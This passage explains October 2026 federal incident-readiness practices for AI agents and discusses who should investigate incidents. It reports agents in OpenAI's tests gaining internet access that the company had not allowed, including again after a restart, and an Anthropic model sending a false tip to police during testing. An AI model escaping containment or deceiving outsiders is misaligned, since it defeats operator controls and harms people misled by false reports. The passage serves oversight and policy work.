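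Preserving data conflicts with promises to customers who want no records kept. It is also unclear who is qualified to conduct independent investigations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a small group of research organizations, such as METR, when established security firms are available. The security firms know more about break-ins but may know less about why a model behaved as it did.

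### The federal practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for developers who train and test AI agents. They cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. The guidance comes from three US agencies, which work on technical standards (NIST), intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA).

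They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The actions need not harm outsiders. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. By these definitions, OpenAI's staff had a reportable event in late May, when they saw that agents had internet access the company had not allowed. The definitions exclude actions that an attacker directed, so most jailbreaks do not count.

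The seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents. OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect agents to find weaknesses often, and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. Developers should use AI for these attacks only where a mistake could not harm critical systems. Johnson adds that executives should hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to restart.

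Developers should also coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. Prompt notification has limited value if detection is slow. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. According to Hoefer, Anthropic didn't detect this until late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The agencies also want developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but the police could have used one only if they had known that an AI had sent the tip and which company's AI it was.
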